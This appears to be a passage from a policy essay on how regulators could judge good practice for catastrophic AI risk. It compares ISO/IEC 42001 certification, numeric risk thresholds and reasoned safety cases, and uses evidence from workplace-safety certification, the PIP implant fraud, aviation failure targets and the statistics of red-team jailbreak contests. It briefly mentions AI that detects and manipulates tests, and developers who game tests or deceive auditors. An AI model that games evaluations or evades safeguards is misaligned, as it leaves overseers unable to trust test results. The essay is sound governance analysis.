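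A risk tolerance is hard to apply directly to a decision about releasing a model, so the developer models how the harm could come about, step by step, and estimates the probability of each step. It uses this analysis to set pairs of thresholds. One threshold in each pair is for a sign of danger, usually what the model can do, and the other is for how well the safeguards must work once the first is reached. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The developer must then protect the model to a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If it cannot reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

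Any two of the tolerance, the model's abilities and the required safeguards determine the third. Suppose society will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophic attack with a model's help. Suppose also that experts estimate that 20 teams a year will try, and that each would have a 5% chance of succeeding with the model's full help and no chance without it. With no safeguards, we should expect about one attack a year (20 × 0.05). Safeguards that meet the tolerance can therefore fail against at most one team in 1,000. If the next model raises each team's chance to 10%, they can fail against at most one team in 2,000.

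With this arithmetic, a regulator could ask developer B which tolerance and which estimates lead to a limit of 1 in 100, and B would have to name them. B could also work out how much its safeguards must improve before it trains a stronger model. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is still time to build strong security and less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

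The calculation is weakest in its intermediate estimates. Nobody reliably knows how many teams would attempt a biological attack, and how much a model would help them succeed is nearly as uncertain. Campos and colleagues propose structured surveys of experts, tied to measurements where possible. For instance, experts could judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. But Campos and colleagues admit that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard threshold keeps the risk below the tolerance. This limitation is serious because the framework's main purpose is to connect the two.

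A wrong threshold could be worse than none. If 200 teams tried instead of 20, safeguards that failed against one in 1,000 would leave a 1 in 100 chance of an attack each year, ten times the tolerance, but the developer would still have passed. A regulator that had accepted the threshold might well stop asking questions, since the appeal of a benchmark is that nobody has to reassess the risks in each case.

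Companies would also have a strong reason to optimise for the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut emissions during them. An AI developer could get a misleading result without deliberate deception. It could train its filter on the 1,000 known attacks in a public test, block 999 of them, and remain badly exposed to the next method someone invents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, describes how companies may similarly game the thresholds or definitions in schemes that sort AI systems into classes, to lighten their regulatory burden. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, also warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

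Campos and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the concern about gaming. They want independent third parties to vet the test methods and run their own tests, and they want testers to try as hard as real attackers would. Testers would also look for dangers missing from the developer's initial list, and developers would keep measuring after release. A private test that changes every few months is much harder to train for than a published list.

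Their position is more that we cannot avoid the problem of wrong numbers. Developer B relies on some estimate of how many people will try to misuse its model, whether or not it has written the estimate down. If the figure is public, a biosecurity expert can say that it is ten times too low, and the developer can change it after an incident. This is a good argument for publishing the number, but a weaker one for letting a company off further questions once it has met the number, as a benchmark usually does.

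### What developers have published so far

Frontier safety frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to a common practice of its own. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. METR, a group that evaluates dangerous capabilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 16 companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, but only 12 had published one. GovAI reports that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks. They are an obvious candidate for good practice, at least in the loose sense of what careful companies already do.

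Good practice in the legal sense must be sufficient as well as common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management that organisations currently use for AI, but describes their effectiveness as uncertain. No standardised external audits exist to check whether companies follow their own frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company stated a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity. OpenAI came fairly close. It quantified severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company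 scored above 10% for measurable thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

Stelling and colleagues also work at SaferAI and took their criteria from Campos's framework, so a low score partly reflects that a company does not share the levels view. They graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Their comparison between companies is probably more informative than the scores themselves. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so a regulator could assemble a much stronger benchmark from commitments that at least one developer has already made. This composite company would score 75% on governance, meaning who decides and who checks, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting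 tolerances and thresholds. Existing practice could therefore supply much of the management side of a benchmark but little of the levels.

Frameworks are also easy to change. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Anthropic explains that the previous version committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

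*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, accepts that people could easily get the impression that the old policy bound Anthropic to pause unilaterally in some conditions, and holds the company responsible for that impression. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that a company will not follow. That may well be right, but it also shows why a regulator should not measure a company against whatever framework the company currently has. The regulator would need to hold the company to a fixed version, or set a minimum that the company could not revise.

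### Requiring a reasoned case

The companies' safety frameworks contain specific measures with little explanation of why they are enough, while the international standards have a careful method but little about frontier AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) examines what each could take from the other. It compares five of the longest-established frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, with four standards documents: ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. It leaves ISO/IEC 42001 out of the detailed comparison because risk management is only one part of what that standard covers.

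They went through the stages of risk management in order and noted what one side included that the other left out or left vague. The table lists the main differences.

| Stage | Stronger in the standards | Stronger in the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Accountable top managers, separate oversight, enough resources | Incident reporting, testing by outsiders |
| Risk criteria | Criteria tied to likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds for particular dangers |
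| Identifying risks | A broad search that covers gaps in knowledge | A specific list of catastrophic risks |
| Analysing risks | Several methods, leading to an estimate of the risk | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones |
| Evaluating risks | A comparison before and after safeguards | Direct links to decisions on release |
| Treating risks | A justified plan and a decision on the remaining risk | Safeguards designed for AI, such as misuse filters |

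The standards have some surprising gaps. Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents, although some frameworks do. They also regard testing by outsiders as crucial for frontier AI, but risk-management standards rarely include it, so a developer could follow ISO/IEC 23894 closely without letting anyone else attack its safeguards.

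The main gap in the frameworks is that they do not clearly connect test results to risk. A framework may link a "high" level of biological capability to certain protections without explaining what probability or scale of harm "high" represents. This leaves it unclear whether "high" for biology and "high" for hacking involve similar risks, or whether a model passes when two tests give conflicting results. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, is stricter. A maker that wants to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device must systematically evaluate how the differences could lead to hazardous situations. Meta's framework also allows comparisons with similar models, but it is unclear whether Meta checks the differences in this way.

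Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI require reasons as well as procedures. A developer would have to explain why it chose its risk criteria, refer to established thresholds in other fields where they exist, and state how it dealt with uncertainty and why it used numbers or words. It would also have to tie each threshold to likelihood and severity, and make its levels consistent across different dangers. Anthropic came closer to this than most by explaining that it loosely modelled its safety levels on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, but this does not show that its levels are strict enough.

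They also recommend explicit rules on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The developer would report how its safeguards work in practice and how it judged them sufficient. It would then assess the residual risk and, if it weighed that risk against the model's benefits, explain how. Guide 51 already calls for an evaluation before and after risk reduction. They found this comparison uncommon, though Microsoft, one of the five developers, makes it when deciding on deployment.

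Ziosi and colleagues come close to asking for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. They ask for justification at each stage but leave open whether the justifications should add up to one complete argument. A benchmark probably has to require a complete argument, because a company could justify every stage separately without showing that its safeguards are sufficient together.

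Such a standard would be much harder for Developer B to meet than ISO/IEC 42001. B could no longer rely on a three-page argument that its model adds little to what attackers can find elsewhere. It would have to express its limit of 1 in 100 as a likelihood and severity of harm, state what it did not know, and compare the result with what other dangerous industries tolerate. In the earlier example, B's limit allowed 500 successful attempts a year. B would have to write down what it expected those 500 users to do next, and biosecurity experts could challenge its answer.

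Anthropic's current policy is an example of this approach. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will reveal that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will be needed. It therefore recommends that if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing the model. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

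A skilled team can write a persuasive argument for almost any conclusion, especially when it also holds most of the evidence. A reviewer with no stated level to judge the argument against may grade how well the document reads, or may check only procedure, because that is easier. Anthropic commits to a third-party compliance review roughly once a year, but the review covers the policy's main procedural commitments, not substantive outcomes. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires a full outside review of the substance only in certain cases, such as when a report covers models above a high capability threshold and its public version omits important information.

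Defenders of the reasoned-case view can reply that the problem is who judges the case, and that a standard or a law could fix it. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case and whether each case is adequate. There is some evidence that outside reviewers can get a developer to change its written case, at least when the developer has invited the review. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automating AI research, then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to make particular revisions to the public report.

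A stronger objection is that a benchmark is useful because it saves effort, and a system of individual arguments gives up much of that saving. Anthropic has committed to a risk report every three to six months. If twelve developers did the same, a regulator would receive between 24 and 48 reports a year, each with its own methods and assumptions. It would need a large expert staff to read them properly, and it would struggle to treat similar companies alike. Standard tests would help even without an agreed pass mark, because every developer could use the same measurements in its case.

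### Four questions behind the disagreement

The choice between these views depends largely on three questions of fact and one of law. The management view depends most on whether certified organisations cause less harm. If certified firms are much safer than similar firms without certificates, a regulator could give an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate substantial weight, even though the standard sets no required level of safety. If the difference is small, or arises mainly because careful firms are more likely to apply, the certificate is useful mostly for the records that come with it.

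The levels view depends on whether testers can measure safeguards well enough to set a pass mark. They would have to estimate how often determined attackers would succeed, including with methods nobody has tried yet. If they can do this within a reasonable margin, there is little reason to let each developer set its own level. Otherwise, a pass mark would be falsely precise, and a reasoned case with openly stated uncertainty would be better.

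The levels view and the reasoned-case view both require new documents, so both depend on whether standards bodies can write the rules in time. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 already exists, which is a considerable advantage. A mediocre standard that regulators can use now might be worth more than a better one that arrives after developers have moved on to a different kind of system.

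It is unclear whether regulators and courts would accept any of these standards as good practice for catastrophic risk. A judge might treat a certificate as strong evidence of care, as one fact among many, or as irrelevant. A British regulator, an American jury and the European Commission, which already has a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, may also reach different conclusions.

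## Whether certified organisations cause less harm

ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so researchers have had little time to study whether the companies that adopt it cause less harm. Several large studies of older management-system standards compare certified firms with similar uncertified ones. The most similar of these standards to ISO/IEC 42001 is OHSAS 18001, a British standard for health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Both set requirements for processes, not results.

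A certified factory could have fewer accidents than its neighbour because certification made it safer (a treatment effect) or because it was already safer (a selection effect). King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, compare the second possibility to a college diploma. Even if college taught students nothing, a diploma would help employers find productive workers, as long as productive people found it easier to get one. Similarly, a certificate could identify careful firms without making them more careful.

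That would be good enough for a customer choosing between suppliers, but not for a regulator. Once a certificate counts as proof of adequate care, careless firms have a strong reason to get one too. King and colleagues note that a signal stops being credible when everyone sends it. A regulator that makes certification the benchmark can therefore rely only on the treatment effect.

### Injuries at work

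The most favourable evidence comes from the United States. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 with workplace-level injury data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced the number of injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. Workplaces with fewer injuries were also more likely to get certified in the first place.

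The sample of certified workplaces was fairly small, at roughly 300 according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. BSI sells certification, and "proven" is stronger than the study supports. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. If a new plant manager who cares about safety replaces the worst machines and also hires a certifier, the analysis would attribute the machines' effect to certification. In *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from LRQA, another certifier, Martin Cottam discusses an earlier version of the study. Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee for health and safety at work, describes the evidence on the most severe injuries as rather imprecise, and those injuries are the cases closest to catastrophic risk.

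The injury data are incomplete. David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency, told Congress that the Bureau's survey captures only an estimated 40% to 70% of workplace injuries. Suppose a plant has 100 injuries a year and records 60 of them. If it still had 100 after certification but recorded only 48, perhaps because managers now had a target to meet, the data would show a 20% fall in injuries although nobody was safer. The data could also understate any benefit of certification, since a good management system should make staff record injuries more thoroughly.

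Danish register data are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification and was 15% lower three years after it, which is practically the same. The risk of reportable accidents overall did not decrease after certification.

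Selection and preparation would each explain this pattern. A company has to build its management system before an auditor can certify it, so it may start to benefit during that work. Dyreborg and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. If preparation is the explanation, the standard does reduce accidents, but their comparison starts too late to show it. However, two years is a long time to prepare for an audit, so selection probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

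*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a national survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, of which 1,898 counted as certified. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 62. After adjustment for sector and size, certification was associated with slightly fewer minor accidents but explained almost none of the variation between firms. Certification was also more common in sectors with more accidents, such as construction and metalworking, so selection here seems to work in the opposite direction from the American study. The survey covered a single period, so it could not follow firms before and after certification. It also relied largely on interviews with managers, and a 37% certification rate seems high for a sample in which more than a quarter of the firms had fewer than ten employees.

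Deaths averaged 0.586 per 1,000 employees at certified firms and 0.046 at the others, which is only weak evidence that certification is dangerous. If each firm counts equally in the average, one death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 per 1,000, so eleven such deaths among the certified firms would produce their entire figure. Although the survey covered more than 5,000 firms, it recorded too few deaths to show much about what causes them.

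ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, is a useful comparison because safety is not its purpose. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly among companies that adopted the standard, but total injury costs did not. A few serious injuries usually account for much of the cost, so orderly management may have prevented minor injuries but done little about the worst accidents.

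Together, these studies suggest that certification reduces ordinary injuries by between nothing and about 20%, which would be respectable for a safety policy. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found that legislation and enforcement also help, but have fairly small effects.

### Pollution, voluntary and compulsory

Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, disagree more sharply. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities with large air emissions, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. The average facility was out of compliance with air-pollution rules for 11% of the months in 2000 and 2001. Certification reduced this share by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months out of 24. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 14 points.

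To deal with self-selection, Potoski and Prakash estimated how likely each facility was to certify, based on its size, inspections, past violations and other characteristics. They then estimated the effect of certification after adjusting for that likelihood. The method works best with a factor that affects the decision to certify but has no separate effect on compliance. They chose the amount a facility emits, reasoning that American clean-air rules mostly govern equipment and reporting, and found similar results without this assumption. Facilities that were about to improve anyway may still have been more likely to certify.

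A companion study, Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), looked at more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones also cut their emissions more than the others. But Nemati, Zheng and Hu's *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* lists several studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance, including the one by King and colleagues. That study covered 7,899 American plants and distinguished between having an environmental management system and having a certificate for it. Certified plants were more likely to have a working system, so the certificate was some evidence of how they were run. Nemati and colleagues suggest that some heavy polluters may get certified to reduce public pressure and attract fewer inspections, in which case certification could do little for the environment or even harm it.

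Compulsory planning is a better test because firms cannot opt into a legal duty. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants under these laws with other plants, using data on just over 31,000 plants in all. Plants that had to plan reduced the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released by more, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

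This is probably the best evidence for the management view, and it fits Coglianese and Crum's argument for management requirements backed by a regulator. But states chose to pass these laws, and those that did may also have inspected their factories more often. Measuring total pounds also treats a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen, so a plant could improve its total without reducing its most dangerous chemical. Bennear's result is also weak evidence about voluntary certificates.

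The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme was closer to the levels view. Participating companies pledged to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals, by any means they liked, to 33% below the 1988 level by the end of 1992 and 50% below it by the end of 1995. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, point out that outsiders could measure progress towards these targets. Under ISO 14001, outsiders can establish that a management system exists but not how it reduces pollution.

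The targets had the side effect of encouraging plants to treat waste after producing it, which was the agency's least preferred method but counted equally towards the pledge. In a sample of about 12,000 plants, participants were more likely to adopt nearly every kind of pollution control, but the programme had its largest effect on this one. An AI developer with a mandatory pass mark might likewise add a crude filter to pass the test when removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would have been safer.

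### Certificates without much practice behind them

Average effects may hide large differences between firms that use their management system and firms that only maintain the paperwork, since both hold the same certificate. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that many companies adopt OHSAS 18001 mainly to look responsible, particularly in dangerous industries where outsiders are watching. They cite Aravind and Christmann's 2011 study of uneven implementation of ISO 14001, among others, for the conclusion that how well such standards work depends largely on how firms put them into practice.

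*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found a small group of adopters that reported plenty of activity on safety procedures but little on specific preventive measures, which the study describes as possible window dressing. Most adopters did not fit this pattern, but the answers were self-reported, so the true number that did could be higher.

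An auditor might pass such a firm partly because documents are much easier to check than results. An auditor with two days at a chemical plant can confirm in ten minutes that every worker has signed a training record, but might need weeks of observation to learn whether workers isolate a pump before opening it. Firms also usually know when the auditor is coming, which gives them time to tidy up. Under the general rules for management-system audits, the certifier agrees the dates with the client in advance.

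Companies choose and pay their own certifiers, so a certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much such arrangements matter in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

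For about half of the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured a sample of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays the auditors. It also relied on readings that a second auditor could repeat at the same chimney, and it is less clear how to recheck a judgement that a company's risk assessment was sound.

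### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. Under EU law it needed approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government designates to assess products before sale. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, which assessed its quality system and the design file for the implants. The file specified an approved medical gel. TÜV then had to inspect PIP periodically to check that it was applying the approved quality system.

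PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance. Jean-Claude Mas, the company's founder, later admitted that he had told staff to hide the evidence from the inspectors. TÜV did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the finished implants. An auditor who compared invoices for the approved gel with the number of implants sold might well have noticed that PIP was buying too little gel to fill them.

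French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the law had required of TÜV. In its 2017 judgment in *Schmitt* (C-219/15), the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Court accepted that their work was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim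 damages from them. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year, but a French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

Notified bodies had a duty to look harder only after a warning, and a well-organised fraud produces few warnings. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires them to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

The PIP case shows that a company can be audited for a decade without anyone checking what its implants contain, although a single case of deliberate fraud cannot show how often certified companies cheat. An AI developer could deceive its auditor in a similar way by presenting the design and test results of a good filter, but running a weaker one for some customers to save computing power. This would be easier to check for a public model than it was for implants, because a tester could open an ordinary account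 without telling the developer and attack the product that customers actually use. That would not work for models that only the developer's staff can reach.

### From frequent injuries to rare disasters

Nobody has shown how certification reduces injuries. Cottam says the American study does not reveal what changes inside a certified organisation, and that finding out would be very valuable. Knowing what changes would help us judge whether the benefit extends to catastrophes.

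The most natural explanation for any reduction in harm at certified organisations is that they learn from experience. A warehouse that records every fall, for example, can soon see that most happen on one wet ramp and fix it. This works because people fall often and the causes stay the same. An AI developer has no record of past catastrophes, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. But it can learn from smaller incidents, such as filter failures and users who obtain part of a dangerous answer. A management system that requires staff to investigate these incidents could reduce the risk of catastrophe, provided that both have the same causes.

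Certified organisations do not always cause less harm. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. Handrails and safety glasses prevent most everyday injuries, but they don't stop a tower from being overfilled with flammable liquid, as happened at Texas City. An AI developer could similarly become very good at handling complaints about biased or offensive answers without learning much about whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

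Some evidence suggests that certified organisations cause less harm. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found that safety improved relative to what would have been expected without certification. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step spreads quickly to the next. Frontier AI development has some of these features, since a mistake in one software update can reach millions of users within hours. But the study covers listed companies that chose to certify, and larger safety gains in complex factories do not show that certification makes a catastrophe less likely.

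Accident counts could not show whether certified developers cause fewer catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year for an uncertified developer and 0.8% for a certified one, the same 20% reduction as in the American injury study. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 35,000 years of operation in each group. With six certified and six uncertified developers, that would take nearly 6,000 years.

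Even if the 20% reduction carries over in full, it may be too small to determine whether a safeguard is adequate. In the earlier example, developer B's limit allowed 500 successful attacks a year and developer A's allowed 5. If certification cut B's successful attacks by 20%, there would still be 400 a year. The difference between the two companies' risk criteria matters far more than any effect of certification that these studies have found, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies set those criteria themselves.

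### Evidence about AI developers

Researchers cannot yet study whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces catastrophic harm, because no AI-enabled catastrophe has happened. The nearest substitute is to compare developers' certification status with independent ratings of how well they manage severe risks.

Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies, including the certificate holders Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's 34% was the highest score. A company can therefore hold a certificate while meeting about a third or less of the criteria that these raters consider important. The two results don't contradict each other, because the raters graded written commitments and certifiers audit processes.

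The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses more than written frameworks in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic again came first, with a C+ overall, but no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Anthropic's safety framework is older than ISO/IEC 42001, so its lead is more likely to reflect selection, in which companies that already take safety seriously seek certification, than an effect of the certificate.

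Researchers could get better evidence without waiting for a disaster. They could attack each developer's safeguards shortly before certification and again a year or two later, do the same with uncertified developers, and compare the changes. They could also record how long each company takes to fix a reported weakness. A dozen companies would be a small sample, but each could supply thousands of test attempts and many separate weaknesses. If certified developers improved faster, that would be the first real evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 helps with catastrophic risk.

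## Whether safeguards can be measured well enough to set a pass mark

An experiment of that kind would give each developer a failure rate, and a committee could then set a performance standard by stating the highest rate it would accept. Engineers in aviation and industrial control have worked to numerical limits for decades, but they seldom show by testing alone that a system meets its limit. For software, they usually do not try to calculate a failure rate.

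### Numbers in aviation and industrial control

American aviation regulators limit the probability of each possible catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, a figure they derived from accident rates. In the past, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. An aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so regulators allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion.

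No manufacturer can check this limit through test flights, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how the failures combine. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software within seconds. Two crews could not, and 346 people died when their aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

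IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that automatically shut down a chemical reactor. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of failure rates.

| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Functions needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
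| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from a tolerable risk. Suppose a reactor would run out of control once every ten years without protection, and the regulator tolerates one such accident in 20,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 3. IEC 61508 provides the bands and the method, but the company or its regulator has to supply the 20,000-year figure. A committee writing a standard for frontier AI could copy the bands and still not know whether developer B's limit was too high.

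The right-hand column is the better model for a misuse filter, because attackers are constantly trying to get past the filter. Developer A, the stricter of the two hypothetical companies, set a limit of 5 successful attacks a year. SIL 1, the least demanding level in industrial control, allows about one dangerous failure every 11 years, so A's limit is nearly 60 times looser. This comparison is rough, since one dangerous answer is much less likely to kill anyone than a failed reactor shutdown.

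The bands apply to random hardware faults, such as a relay that wears out. Engineers can estimate how often this happens from thousands of similar relays. A software bug is present from the start, and the same conditions trigger it every time. For software and design faults, IEC 61508 therefore requires development methods such as design reviews, code analysis and several kinds of testing. The requirements get stricter at higher levels, and a team that omits a highly recommended method must justify the omission. Aviation's main software standard takes a similar approach and assigns no failure rate to software.

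A model's vulnerability to misuse is more like a software bug than a worn relay, because the weakness exists before anyone finds it. Defenders of the management view can fairly point out that IEC 61508, a leading safety standard, relies on process where failures come from design. Defenders of stated levels can reply that IEC 61508 prescribes specific engineering methods and ties them to a target, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation choose both. A process standard modelled on IEC 61508 would go well beyond ISO/IEC 42001, because it would have to list the methods a developer must use to build and attack its safeguards. However, software engineers have had far longer than AI developers to learn which methods work.

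### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers make *n* attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds. If the safeguard's true failure rate is *p* per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The earlier figures of 300 attempts without a safeguard failure for developer B's limit and 30,000 for developer A's come from this formula.

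If the testers succeed once, the number of attempts needed to show that a safeguard meets A's limit of 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000. A developer also needs a safeguard much better than the limit to be confident of passing. If the true success rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of 30,000 attempts with no successes would be only 22%. At 1 in 100,000, it would be 74%.

If each attempt took an expert an hour, 30,000 attempts would take about 17 working years. Amateurs can make far more attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models. They sent 5.7 million messages in 12 days, or about 220,000 per model, and 2.8% succeeded. Among the models that Gray Swan ranked, the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

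Even the best of these models therefore failed thirty times as often as a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow. Testers could have found this out with little testing, because a safeguard that fails 0.3% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. It is much easier to show that a weak safeguard misses a strict limit than to show that a strong one meets it.

### Attackers who learn

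The 3/*n* rule assumes that attempts are independent and resemble later attacks. The contest casts doubt on independence. Only 1,179 participants (26%) broke any safeguard, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent the average of about 1,260 messages would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Many of those who failed probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill and repeated use of methods that worked must also explain some of the uneven results.

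Real attackers learn from their failed attempts and from each other. Once someone finds a method that works, others can use it for other questions, so one weakness can cause thousands of safeguard failures. Suppose a developer's test includes 30,000 attempts, none of which gets past the safeguards, but they consist of 100 methods with 300 variations each, and all variations of a method succeed or fail together. The test then has 100 independent trials instead of 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.01%. The developer could report 30,000 attempts without a safeguard failure in either case.

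Testers also cannot sample attack methods that nobody has invented yet. Crash tests do not have this problem, because the barrier does not adapt to the car. Since attackers can develop new methods, a clean result for an AI safeguard in March may be weak evidence of how well it will work in September, even if the developer changes nothing.

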